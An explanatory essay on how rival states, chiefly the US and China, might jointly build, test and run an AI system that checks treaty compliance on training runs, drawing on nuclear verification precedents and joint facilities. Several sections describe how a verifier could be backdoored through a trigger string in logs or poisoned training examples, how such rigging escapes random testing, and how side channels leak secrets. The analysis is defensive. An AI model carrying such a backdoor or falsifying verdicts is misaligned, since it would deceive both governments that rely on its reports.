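# Building and controlling an AI verifier shared by rival states

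## What a shared AI verifier would do and what each side fears

A shared AI verifier is an AI system that rival states would jointly use to check whether each is keeping an agreement. It would examine monitoring evidence, such as sensor readings, computer logs and inventories, and classify each case as compliant, a violation or undetermined. The inspected state is the one whose conduct is in question, and the inspecting state is the one that wants assurance. Rivals are usually both, since each wants to monitor the other.

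No shared AI verifier exists. Arms inspections have so far relied on people and fairly simple instruments. An agreement about computing would generate more raw monitoring data (evidence that nobody has yet interpreted) than a team of inspectors could read, and the inspected state would refuse to show much of it to any foreigner. An AI system would be an attractive addition to existing methods because it could read all the data, and its operators could wipe its memory afterwards. Making the system more capable would not settle whether two hostile governments could both trust it.

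### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that month, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the deal in a few sentences. China's official statement on the summit was one page long and gave little detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

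An incident channel lets one government tell the other that an intrusion was an accident, but it doesn't let the other check the claim. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on this problem. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he said, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

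When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contains that understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the dialogue (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

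Researchers have gone further than the diplomats, though only in theory. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which works on international AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose twelve authors include scholars based in China, the United States and Britain. The paper discusses how to turn broad governance goals into claims that can be checked, and it sorts verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. It also considers how the United States and China might do verification research that both would trust. It describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

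None of this creates a shared verifier. The governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but the paper is not binding. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### A reference case

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a possible treaty between the United States and China, which Daley calls deliberately demanding. It covers training runs, the long computations that set a new AI model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The two states agree to declare in advance every training run that uses more than a specified amount of computation on covered chips. They prohibit any run above that threshold unless its owner has declared it and it is open to monitoring. National law in each country requires laboratories, cloud providers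 and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat, a permanent expert staff governed jointly by the two states, compares those records with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggests a breach, the secretariat asks for access to the site. An AI verifier would do the reading and comparing that this work requires.

The agreement would give both states warning while leaving each free to build what it likes. Daley acknowledges that he assumes, rather than proves, that both states want this warning. If both expect to go on developing AI, and neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, each gains from not being surprised. But if a lead could be decisive, the state in front has no reason to join. Daley also leaves out the other countries that host chips and cloud services, whose cooperation a real regime would need.

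Daley gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the two states together declare 200 runs a year and 1 in 100 is a violation, for instance because the run used far more computation than its owner declared or because somebody cut it off from the agreed monitoring. Suppose also that the verifier misses 10% of violations, wrongly reports a violation in 2% of compliant runs and, for simplicity, never answers "cannot tell". These figures cover only declared runs. Runs in secret data centres are a different problem, because someone must first find the machines.

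### Three jobs, with different secrets at stake

The verifier's least sensitive job would be to interpret sensor data. Both states may be allowed to hold the readings from power meters, satellites and network sensors, and the verifier would judge whether, for example, a month of electricity use fits the declared run. A state that doubts the verdict can have its own analysts examine the same readings.

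Auditing computer records inside a sealed room requires more trust. The logs and training code stay on the inspected state's territory and only the verdict comes out, so the inspecting state has to rely on an audit it cannot repeat at home.

In the most ambitious version, the verifier reads secrets from both sides. The inspecting state may have intelligence about an unlisted building but refuse to reveal it because that would expose a source. The inspected state has complete chip logs that it will not hand over. A verifier that saw both could check one against the other and release only a one-word result.

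Cryptography can already do this for small, exact questions. In the millionaires' problem, the textbook example, two people find out which of them is richer without either revealing how much they have. Such protocols need the question to be written as a precise computation, and "do these logs fit this declaration?" is hard to write that way when the logs have gaps and the engineers have explanations for them. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes using a capable AI model as the trusted third party, an arrangement it calls a Trusted Capable Model Environment.

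The set-up takes its form from cryptography. Parties P₁ to Pₙ hold private data x₁ to xₙ and want to compute y = F(x₁, …, xₙ), where F is a function they have agreed on. The answer must be correct, and no party may learn anything about another's data. In the reference case, x₁ would be the inspected state's logs, x₂ the inspecting state's intelligence, F the rule in the treaty and y the verdict. The parties agree beforehand on the model, the wording of its instructions, the inputs it will accept and the outputs it may give. In the millionaires' version, the inputs are two whole numbers of fixed length, and the only permitted outputs are "first" and "second".

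A shared verifier must meet three conditions. First, the model must be stateless, keeping nothing from the data it has processed, so that no later question can draw out an earlier secret and no party suffers for its history. Second, its output must be restricted. Shumailov and his co-authors treat this as part of wider control over information, which flows in and out on paths the parties fix in advance, and they want the parties to be able to verify that the right model, instructions and limits are in force. Third, the model must be trustworthy, which for them means that it can do the task and behaves as all the parties expect.

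Restricting the verifier's output to one of three verdicts limits how much information it can reveal. Each verdict carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits, so two hundred verdicts a year carry at most 317 bits, about as much as forty characters of ordinary text. That is a tight limit compared with a visit by inspectors, though forty characters can still hold a password or a pair of map coordinates. The limit also applies only to the verdicts themselves, and information can escape through side channels, such as the time the machine takes to answer.

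To show what full compliance might look like, Shumailov and colleagues imagine a publicly known model built directly into hardware. The parties compare radiographs of the chip with its blueprints. The chip has only erasable memory, which they clear by switching it off and on, and it sits in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The closest existing equipment is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. In January 2025 the versions on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips could neither keep data in memory confidential nor guarantee that none carried over between cases, so operators would have to isolate the machines and cut the power after each case. In practice, proving to outsiders what is running also requires a model whose weights are public, which lets an adversary practise on a copy until they find inputs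 that fool it.

The proposal acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, partly unavoidably, because instructions in ordinary language do not specify one exact function. More important for rival states, it assumes that somebody has already vetted the model and found no known backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a secret signal. It suggests that a neutral host run the model, but the host cannot guarantee that the weights are free of backdoors. Washington and Beijing would disagree over exactly that, so the proposal does more to protect secrets than to show that the verdict is honest.

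### Leakage and rigging

The inspected state fears leaking secrets. Daley lists what an adversary could learn while checking a single training run: how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Even a series of summary reports leaks information, because their timing can reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. An adversary who stores the data can also analyse it again in ten years with better systems.

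The inspecting state fears that the other side will tamper with the verifier. A rigged verifier might work perfectly in every demonstration and then clear the one run it should have flagged.

Arms-control specialists call the answers to these two fears certification and authentication. Certification is the inspected state's assurance that the equipment will not leak its secrets. Authentication is the inspecting state's assurance that the equipment works as agreed and that nobody has rigged it. Any information barrier, which is equipment that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer, needs both. In practice they conflict, because the inspecting state would like to open the machine after use, probe it and take it home, while the inspected state would like nothing that has touched its secrets ever to leave the building. Each rival both inspects and is inspected, so each has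 both worries about the same machine.

Daley argues that fear of espionage and doubt about compliance reinforce each other. Fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of espionage. Better AI analysis speeds up this cycle because it finds more violations and infers more secrets from the same data. Daley proposes "filterability", which means that the monitoring channel should separate the compliance claim from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the channel collected, kept and disclosed. He regards it as conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile state.

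An AI verifier is harder to authenticate than a radiation detector. Engineers can read a circuit diagram or a short program line by line, but they can't tell what a model's weights do by reading them. Training adjusts billions of these weights step by step until the model produces the right outputs on a large set of examples. Whoever chose the examples could have included some that teach the model a backdoor.

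A hash can partly help. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. If both states record the hash of the weights when they approve them, each can confirm years later that the machine still has the same file. But matching hashes don't prove that the approved model was honest to begin with.

### What the two kinds of error add up to

An honest verifier will still be wrong at times. A missed violation clears a state that has cheated, and a false alarm accuses one that has complied. With the invented figures, an average year looks like this:

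| | Verdict "violation" | Verdict "compliant" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 runs that violate | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 198 runs that comply | 4.0 | 194.0 |

The verifier misses a violation only about once in five years, but false accusations are a bigger problem. It reports nearly six violations a year, and about four of those reports accuse a state that has done nothing wrong. The verifier wrongly flags only one compliant run in fifty, but compliant runs outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so most of its accusations are false. If one run in ten were a violation, five accusations out of six would be correct. At the example's rate of one violation in 100 runs, the false alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.9% before true accusations outnumbered false ones.

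An accusation from such a machine justifies further investigation but is a poor reason to retaliate. Its designers could make it less quick to accuse, but it would then miss more violations, and engineering cannot determine the right balance. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The two governments based these numbers on how much doubt they would accept, not on seismology, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

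### How much testing can prove

The states would want to measure the error rates before relying on the verifier. If it fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent, randomly chosen trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials with no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That is 10% after 30 trials and 1% after 300. If there is one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

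False alarms and missed violations need separate trials. To show that the false alarm rate is below 0.9%, testers need about 330 compliant runs with no false alarms. That is less than two years of declarations in the example, but someone must know for certain that those runs complied. Missed violations are much harder to measure. Real violations occur twice a year, so collecting 300 would take 150 years. The states would have to stage violations and agree that these resemble what a determined cheat would do.

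The rule is weakest on that last condition. It holds for cases drawn at random from the population the verifier will handle in service, but a cheating state picks the case on which the verifier does worst. The rule is even weaker against a backdoor. If the trigger is one particular string in a log file, 3,000 random trials will almost certainly not contain it, and the verifier will pass them all.

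### Who would build it and who would control it

If testing cannot rule out rigging, much depends on who made the verifier and who has had access to it since. The rivals could develop one verifier jointly, with engineers from both sides involved throughout. They could have a neutral international body run the verifier for them. Or each could build its own verifier, apply it to the same raw monitoring data and compare verdicts. Any of these arrangements could use an open design, published so that anyone may examine it.

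Every arrangement must assign four powers. A state that holds the weights and the machines that run them could copy the verifier, search it for blind spots or replace it. The power to approve changes is needed to repair faults, but it is also the easiest way to introduce a fault after the original tests are over. A state with the power to stop the verifier can protect itself if the machine leaks information, but it can also switch the machine off just before it would reveal a violation. The fourth power is settling disputes, which means deciding what happens when a state rejects a verdict or two verifiers disagree. With four false accusations a year in the example, that power would be used regularly.

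## Building one verifier jointly

Joint development means neither government has to accept a machine the other built in private. Engineers from the two states agree on a written specification, divide the work, inspect the design and parts, test the machine together and seal it, though someone could cheat at any of these steps.

The specification sets what the verifier may read, what answers it may give and how often it may be wrong. A state can cheat at this stage by influencing how it is drafted. If the state plans to split one large training run among several data centres, it could press for wording that counts each centre separately, and a verifier that worked exactly as specified would then clear the run. The other state's best protection is to list the ways it would cheat in the first state's place and test the draft against each one before anyone writes code.

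Once the teams divide the work, whoever writes a component alone can hide a flaw in it. The other side's engineers therefore need to review the source code and compile it on their own computers. If both states' compiled files have the same hash, nobody added anything after the review. Reviewers may still miss a deliberate flaw that looks like an honest mistake.

Parts are harder to check than drawings. A circuit board can match its plan exactly and still carry one substituted chip. To detect the swap, the inspecting state has to take parts home and open them. The inspected state will agree to that only for parts that have never been near its secrets.

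In the joint tests, each side should bring its own cases and choose their order at the last moment, so that nobody can rig the machine to pass cases known in advance. After the tests, both sides fit seals and record the hashes of the software and weights. From then on, the inspected state has the best opportunity to cheat, because the machine is in its building. Returning inspectors can check for a broken seal or a changed hash, but they must read the memory with their own equipment, because anyone who alters the machine can also make it report the old hash.

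### The Trilateral Initiative

American and Russian weapons laboratories have been through most of this procedure with a much simpler instrument. The project began in Vienna on 17 September 1996, according to *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative* (Nicholas, 2023). Its founders were Russia's atomic energy minister, the US energy secretary and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. They wanted the IAEA to confirm that plutonium and uranium removed from weapons programmes did not go back into them. Some of this material was still in forms that would reveal warhead design secrets.

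A historical account printed with an article by Persbo and Bjørningstad (2008) describes four levels of ambition. The lowest covered only unclassified material, and the highest involved tracking warheads from the moment they left their delivery systems. The working group chose to accept classified material without trying to prove that it came from a warhead. The group also had a rule of thumb, never formally adopted, that a state might change the strategic balance by taking back about 1% of the monitored stock. That figure determined how many containers inspectors would sample.

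The group first looked for an instrument that could measure freely without being able to extract a secret. It found none, so it put sensitive instruments behind an information barrier. Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* lists the three questions to be answered: is there plutonium in the container, is it weapons-grade, and is there more of it than the threshold agreed for that site? Gamma rays would identify the plutonium and its grade, and a neutron count would help to give the mass. Inspectors would see a green light for yes and a red light for no.

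Having any one party supply the equipment would cause problems. If the IAEA provided a device, the Americans and Russians would test it by secret methods, and might reject it without giving a reason or never return it. If they accepted it, the IAEA would have to make sure that they had not tampered with it. The group concluded that all three parties should design, manufacture, test and authenticate the equipment together.

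They never got that far. In 2002 the two governments declared the study complete and closed it. According to Persbo and Bjørningstad's article, the new Bush administration had rejected a disarmament agenda that included support for the Initiative, and Putin's government was less enthusiastic about the Initiative than its predecessor. A separate US-Russian plutonium agreement in 2000 had also drawn political attention away from it. Mayhew adds that the parties had not settled how to authenticate the equipment, who would pay, or when material counted as irreversibly removed from weapons use. He thinks they could probably have resolved all three with more time. Money does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since one unofficial estimate put the cost at $10 million a year.

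### The AVNG

The laboratories carried on without the IAEA. Their prototype was the AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays). American and Russian experts designed it together, and the Russian nuclear centre VNIIEF in Sarov built it under contract with Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, according to *Reference material manufacture and certification for the AVNG*. The AVNG tested for the presence of plutonium, a mass above 2 kg, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, which indicates weapons-grade material. VNIIEF demonstrated it to a joint American and Russian audience in June 2009, according to *AVNG system objectives and concept*.

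Russia played the inspected state, and it could trust the machine fairly easily because it had built it. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, expects the inspected state to supply the equipment even in a joint project, because its nuclear sites have their own safety and security rules. The Russian engineers built an information barrier in several layers, so that the failure of one would not expose the data, and the machine disabled itself if anyone opened it. Their barrier closely resembled American ones from the 1990s. Luke attributes the resemblance to both countries having the same secrets to protect rather than to their cooperation.

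The Americans had to do more to gain assurance. They helped design the machine, knew how it worked, and took part in joint measurements of plutonium samples with known properties. The testers had sources with masses and isotope ratios above and below the thresholds. *AVNG system demonstration* describes a secure mode for classified items, which showed only the red and green lights, and an open mode, which displayed the full measurements of unclassified items. *AVNG authentication features* explains that the monitors could also have the order of measurements chosen at random. In an American demonstration of similar equipment, described in *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the visiting Russians picked a plutonium oxide sample for a second measurement and then examined the machine up close.

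Luke calls the joint measurements less than ideal for authentication, though they gave the Americans some confidence. Because the machine had two modes, somebody could rig it to measure correctly in open mode and give false answers in secure mode. Running known samples through secure mode as well would expose a crude trick, but not one triggered by a particular feature of a real item.

The AVNG never checked a declaration under a treaty because no treaty called for it, and the IAEA would still have had to authenticate it independently. The machine answered three yes-or-no questions, and nearly thirteen years passed between the meeting in Vienna and its demonstration in Sarov. The experts met in person twice a year in the early stages, spoke by telephone every month and emailed freely, but Luke thinks they should have communicated more. He also says the project took far too long, and he attributes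 the delay partly to staff turnover, budgets and policymakers. Overall, he concludes that adversaries can design an instrument together, but that it takes a great deal of work.

The AVNG was also easier to specify than an AI verifier would be, because its task was narrow and both sides assumed from the start that all three measurements needed protection. Russia therefore never had to analyse which secrets each measurement might reveal. Luke doubts that anyone can usefully develop information barriers before a specific agreement defines what they must measure. Whether logs fit a declaration is a much less precise question than whether a box holds more than 2 kg of plutonium, so the specification for an AI verifier would take longer to negotiate.

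### Britain and Norway

In the UK-Norway Initiative, a state with nuclear weapons and one that had renounced them jointly studied how inspectors might verify the dismantling of warheads. About 20 representatives of British and Norwegian institutes agreed to the study at a meeting in London in March 2007. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo wrote up the project in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* for VERTIC, a British non-governmental organisation that served as its independent observer. The work included an information barrier and managed access, the rules for letting foreigners into a weapons plant without showing them everything. The two countries practised managed access in an exercise with a preparatory visit and a monitoring visit.

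Sharing the design of a barrier is legally easier than sharing what it measures. Norwegian engineers could study the instrument, but Britain could not let them see readings that revealed the design of a real warhead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire such weapons, and Persbo and Bjørningstad ask whether even an accidental leak would break it. Norway would therefore have to trust the indicator light on the instrument when it most wanted to see the readings. Persbo and Bjørningstad call the search for absolute confirmation "a fool's errand" and conclude that any verification scheme must accept some uncertainty.

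Britain and the United States have had an easier task than rivals would. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* describes their joint work from 2000 to 2015. A 1958 agreement lets the two countries exchange classified weapons information, so their scientists could try experimental equipment on actual warheads. If a barrier failed, the secret went to someone authorised to receive it. Washington and Beijing have no such agreement. Even though Britain and the United States are allies, minor issues at first escalated into disagreement and mistrust when they rehearsed a visit to the British weapons plant at Burghfield in 2002, so rivals should expect worse.

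### Taking copies apart

An inspecting state cannot open a machine that has just measured a secret, but it can open an identical one that has not. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues describe how this works in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*. The inspected state presents several supposedly identical copies of a device. The inspectors choose at random which copy will do the measuring and which they will take home, where they have the time and equipment to take it apart.

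Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspectors choose one for use and dismantle the other nine. If the inspected state rigs a single copy, the chance that the inspectors choose it for use is one in ten. Otherwise they dismantle it, and they find the rigging if their examination can reveal it at all. Rigging more copies makes matters worse for the cheat, because at least one rigged copy is then certain to be among the nine.

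Dismantling fewer copies gives much weaker protection. If the inspectors use one of the ten copies and dismantle only one other, a state that rigs k copies succeeds when the copy in use is rigged and the dismantled one is clean. This happens with probability (k/10) × ((10 − k)/9), which is highest at k = 5, at about 28%.

MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection does not solve every problem. The copies must stay identical after the selection, and the one in use may be in a foreign weapons plant, so the inspectors need an unbroken record of where it has been and who has touched it. Random selection also lets the inspectors examine a copy in a better place, but they still have to examine it. MacArthur and colleagues recommend building the equipment from small modules, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to carry home but also easier to lose track of.

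Examining more randomly selected devices does not help find a flaw in the software, because every device carries the same copy. Suppose all ten devices have a hidden fault, nine are examined, and an examiner has a one-in-five chance of finding the fault in a single device. If the fault is physical and the examinations are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. If the fault is in the software, the chance stays at 20%, because the examiner sees nothing new after the first copy. Random selection could only help check that the copies are identical, and a hash already shows that.

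### Training the same model twice

If the verifier is a trained model, both rivals need control over how it is trained. They could first agree on the training program and the model's design. Each state would then contribute examples of compliant and violating runs, and both would review the full collection and record its hash so that any later change could be detected. Finally, each state would train the model on its own machines, and they would compare the hashes of the resulting weights. If one side departed from the agreed procedure in a way that changed the weights, the hashes would differ.

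Training also uses random numbers, which typically set the starting weights and the order of the examples. A computer generates them from one number called the seed. A state that chose the seed alone could try thousands in private and keep one whose model happened to miss a kind of violation useful to that state. To prevent this, each state picks a long random number and publishes only its hash, which commits the state to the number without revealing it. Once both hashes are public, the states disclose their numbers, check them against the hashes and combine them into the seed. The seed is then unpredictable if at least one state chose its number honestly.

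The states must fix the data and the program before they disclose the numbers, or one of them could tailor its examples to the seed. The state that discloses second learns the result first and could back out if it dislikes it. The agreement should treat refusal to disclose as a breach, since a fresh draw would give that state another try. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest using several hashing methods in parallel where a commitment has to be exceptionally credible, so that a weakness in one method would not be enough to fake the commitment.

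In practice, it is hard to get two honest runs to match. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. Subtracting first and then adding the 1 gives 1. AI chips add thousands of numbers at once and may combine them in a different order on each run. The differences are tiny at first, but each training step builds on the previous one, so by the end the two sets of weights can differ throughout even though nobody cheated. Comparing hashes would show that the weights differ, but not whether rounding or sabotage was the cause.

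Engineers can force a fixed order of operations using settings in common training software. This usually slows training because it rules out some of the fastest methods. It also works best when both sides have the same type and number of chips and the same software versions. The United States and China would find that difficult to arrange because American export controls restrict Chinese access to advanced chips. If both states did use one American-designed chip, China would have reason to worry that a flaw in the chip affected both runs in the same way, so that the hashes matched despite the flaw.

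Repeating the whole training also doubles the computing bill. A cheaper method is for the first state to save the weights at intervals and record a hash of each save, and for the second state to repeat only some of the segments between saves. The second state chooses those segments at random after the first has committed to all the hashes. If it repeats 100 of 1,000 segments, it has about an 88% chance of catching the first state if 20 segments were tampered with, but only a 10% chance if one was. For a model used to decide whether a rival has broken a treaty, repeating everything is probably worth the money.

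Matching hashes prove that both states followed the same recipe, but they don't prove that the recipe or the data is clean. If one state planted a backdoor in its examples, the backdoor would end up in both files. Each state can screen the other's contribution, but a few harmful examples among millions are hard to find, particularly when each example looks reasonable alone.

Repeating the training has another drawback, which is that both states must hold all the data. A state will least want to hand over the examples that would make the best training material, such as evasion methods known only from espionage. Harack and colleagues expect both sides to verify the monitoring equipment while keeping secret some of the data they use to judge compliance. A state could likewise save its most sensitive examples for its own tests of the finished model, but it would then find some weaknesses without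 being able to tell its partner how it found them.

### The chips underneath

The verifier also needs hardware that both states trust. Harack and colleagues, who deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, argue that states can verify computer systems together if they start with the hardware. Inspectors would check a facility's equipment intensively at first, then return for repairs, random visits and challenge inspections. Cameras and other sensors would watch for tampering without reading the computations. Once the states trust the hardware, it can show each state which software is running.

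Advanced chips are the weak point. They contain tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody has a way to image them all without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so dismantling dozens cannot show for certain what is inside the one in use. Random inspection helps only if a cheat would have to modify many chips rather than one. Making the chips jointly would avoid the problem, but companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and their governments, closely guard the designs and production methods.

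The states could instead use older, simpler chips that inspectors can examine under a microscope, but these are much slower. Or they could let untrusted advanced chips do the calculations while simpler equipment, which both sides can inspect, controls what goes in and out. For a shared verifier, this would limit leaks better than it would prevent rigging, because a tampered chip could still change "violation" to "compliant", and the equipment would let the false verdict through as a permitted one-word answer. The states might run the same weights on two makes of chip in the same room and investigate any case in which the verdicts differed.

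Washington and Moscow may never have both trusted the same chip design, though that would be hard to prove. The AVNG is not a clear counterexample. Russia accepted the machine for use at its own site, while the United States gained some confidence in it from joint tests but never had to rely on it for a treaty. Rivals can still cooperate without trusting every component. Harack and colleagues credit specially developed equipment with letting the United States check missiles leaving a Soviet plant under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That equipment performed a far narrower task than an AI model does, and inspectors could compare its results with other evidence about the missiles.

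### What the partners could learn or sabotage

Joint work carries risks even if the verifier never enters service. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four: safety research may make AI systems more capable in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose national secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They compare four fields and judge research on verification and on shared protocols less challenging for rivals to pursue together than joint infrastructure or methods of evaluating AI models.

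Their reasoning is strongest for simple checks on facts the parties already know. A method for confirming how much computation a training run used need not improve anyone's AI. They compare such a method to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of fixed resolution. They also note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, which were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

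That argument is weaker for an AI verifier than for cameras, seals and hashing methods. The verifier has to be a capable model, and engineers who train one together will learn each other's techniques. To teach it to recognise suspicious logs, they must also discuss how real laboratories run their machines.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could insert "verification backdoors" and later pretend to comply, and that the difficulty of hiding one would vary greatly with the mechanism. They propose developing the system openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. Even without sabotage, joint development carries a risk, because the engineers who build the verifier will know which inputs cause it to make errors and will take that knowledge home. Anyone who worked on the AVNG knew that its mass threshold was 2 kg, but that did not help them to imitate plutonium. By contrast, knowing how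 an AI model misinterprets a gap in the logs could be enough to hide a training run.

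## Running a joint facility: the space station, ITER and CERN

Once a shared verifier is built, somebody has to run it for as long as the agreement lasts, including in years when the two governments are barely speaking. The AVNG offers little guidance on this because it was never used under a treaty. Three civilian facilities offer more. The United States and Russia have run the International Space Station since 1998 with Canada, Japan and a group of European states. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has seven members: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and the European Union's nuclear energy community, Euratom. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to some two dozen states, most of them European. Russia never joined CERN, but Russian institutes worked there for decades.

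Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 strained all three. Russia remained a partner in the space station and ITER, but CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024.

### What the founding agreements provide

The space station's partners signed their agreement in January 1998, and Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces the text. The agreement took effect between the United States and Russia in March 2001, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets out ITER's terms, and the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), published by CERN, sets out CERN's.

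| | Space station | ITER | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Each partner owns and controls the modules it supplies | The ITER Organization can hold property, and hands the reactor to France for decommissioning | CERN builds and operates its own laboratories |
| Decisions | The space agencies aim for consensus, and separate memoranda cover deadlock | Unanimity on the director-general, total budget, cost shares and new members; on most other matters, weighted votes if consensus fails | One vote per state: usually a simple majority, two-thirds for new programmes, unanimity for new members |
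| Contributions | Modules, services and barter, plus a share of common running costs | Components, seconded staff and cash | Cash, on a scale based on national income |
| Technical knowledge | Partners exchange what they need to join and run the modules safely, within national law | Members license their ITER inventions to each other; older trade secrets have more protection | CERN publishes its results; members may withhold information for security reasons |
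| Leaving | One year's written notice | Notice possible after ten years, but never for the host | Notice possible after seven years |

The voting rules would be hard to apply to a verifier with two owners. Majority voting works at CERN because no single state can block the others on ordinary business. In a body with two equal members, a majority requires both, so each has a veto. If votes were weighted by payment instead, the member that paid more would win every vote. ITER has more members, so the same weighting would not give one of them control. Europe pays almost half of the construction costs and the other six members split the rest equally, according to Law Insider's *The ITER Project Clause Samples*, so Europe would still need an ally to win a simple majority.

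### The space station: American power, Russian engines

Each partner keeps legal control over its own modules and its own citizens on board the space station. The United States paid for and owns Zarya, the first part of the station to reach orbit, although a Russian company built it.

In practice, the Russian and American segments of the space station depend on each other. Thin air at an altitude of about 400 km slows the station, so it gradually sinks. Engines on the Russian segment and on visiting Russian Progress cargo ships have provided most of the thrust to raise it again. Gyroscopes in the American segment hold the station's orientation using only electricity, but they can absorb a limited amount of momentum before Russian thrusters have to relieve them. In return, the American solar arrays supply electricity that the Russian modules need.

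On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops entered Ukraine and Washington announced new sanctions, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked on Twitter who would save the International Space Station from an uncontrolled fall onto the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. That July his successor, Yuri Borisov, told Vladimir Putin that Russia had decided to leave after 2024. NASA said it had received no formal notice, which the station agreement requires a year in advance. The same month, the two agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members. In April 2023 NASA announced that Russia had committed to the station until at least 2028.

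Russia had almost nothing to lose by threatening to leave the space station, but if it had left, its cosmonauts would have had no other station to use and its modules would have been short of power. The Americans could not have kept the station in orbit for long without Russian engines. They also could not legally expel Russia, because the agreement has no expulsion clause.

That dependence has since weakened, at least on the American side. Between the last space shuttle flight in 2011 and the first crewed SpaceX Dragon flight in 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian Soyuz capsules. An American Cygnus cargo ship raised the station's orbit in June 2022, and a Dragon did the same in November 2024. These ships don't replace everything the Russian engines do, but they make a Russian departure less dangerous. The owners of a verifier should expect something similar,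 because a state that relies on its rival for an essential part has a strong reason to develop a substitute. The arrangement may then lose its main safeguard without anyone changing the treaty.

### The air leak

The station's partners have also spent seven years disagreeing about a leak in PrK, a tunnel that connects the Russian module Zvezda to a docking port at the back of the station. The leak was discovered in September 2019, and by the end of 2021 crews had found at least six cracks, which they covered with sealant and plastic film, according to The Insider's *«Роскосмос» законсервирует переходную камеру на модуле «Звезда»*. In February 2024 NASA officials said the loss had doubled to just over 0.9 kg of air a day. It peaked at about 1.68 kg a day that April, and NASA gave the leak its highest risk rating (Antena 3's *Rusia nu a reușit nici după 7 ani să repare scurgerea*, citing figures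 from NASA's inspector general).

Both agencies knew that the station was losing air, but they disagreed about the cause and the danger. According to 24 Kanal's *Все дуже погано*, the American side suggested metal fatigue, structural loads or manufacturing defects, while Russian specialists considered a catastrophic failure unlikely and said they could manage the leak. Robert Cabana, a former NASA astronaut, told CNN that the Russians thought it was safe to carry on, the Americans thought it was unsafe, and neither could prove its case to the other's satisfaction.

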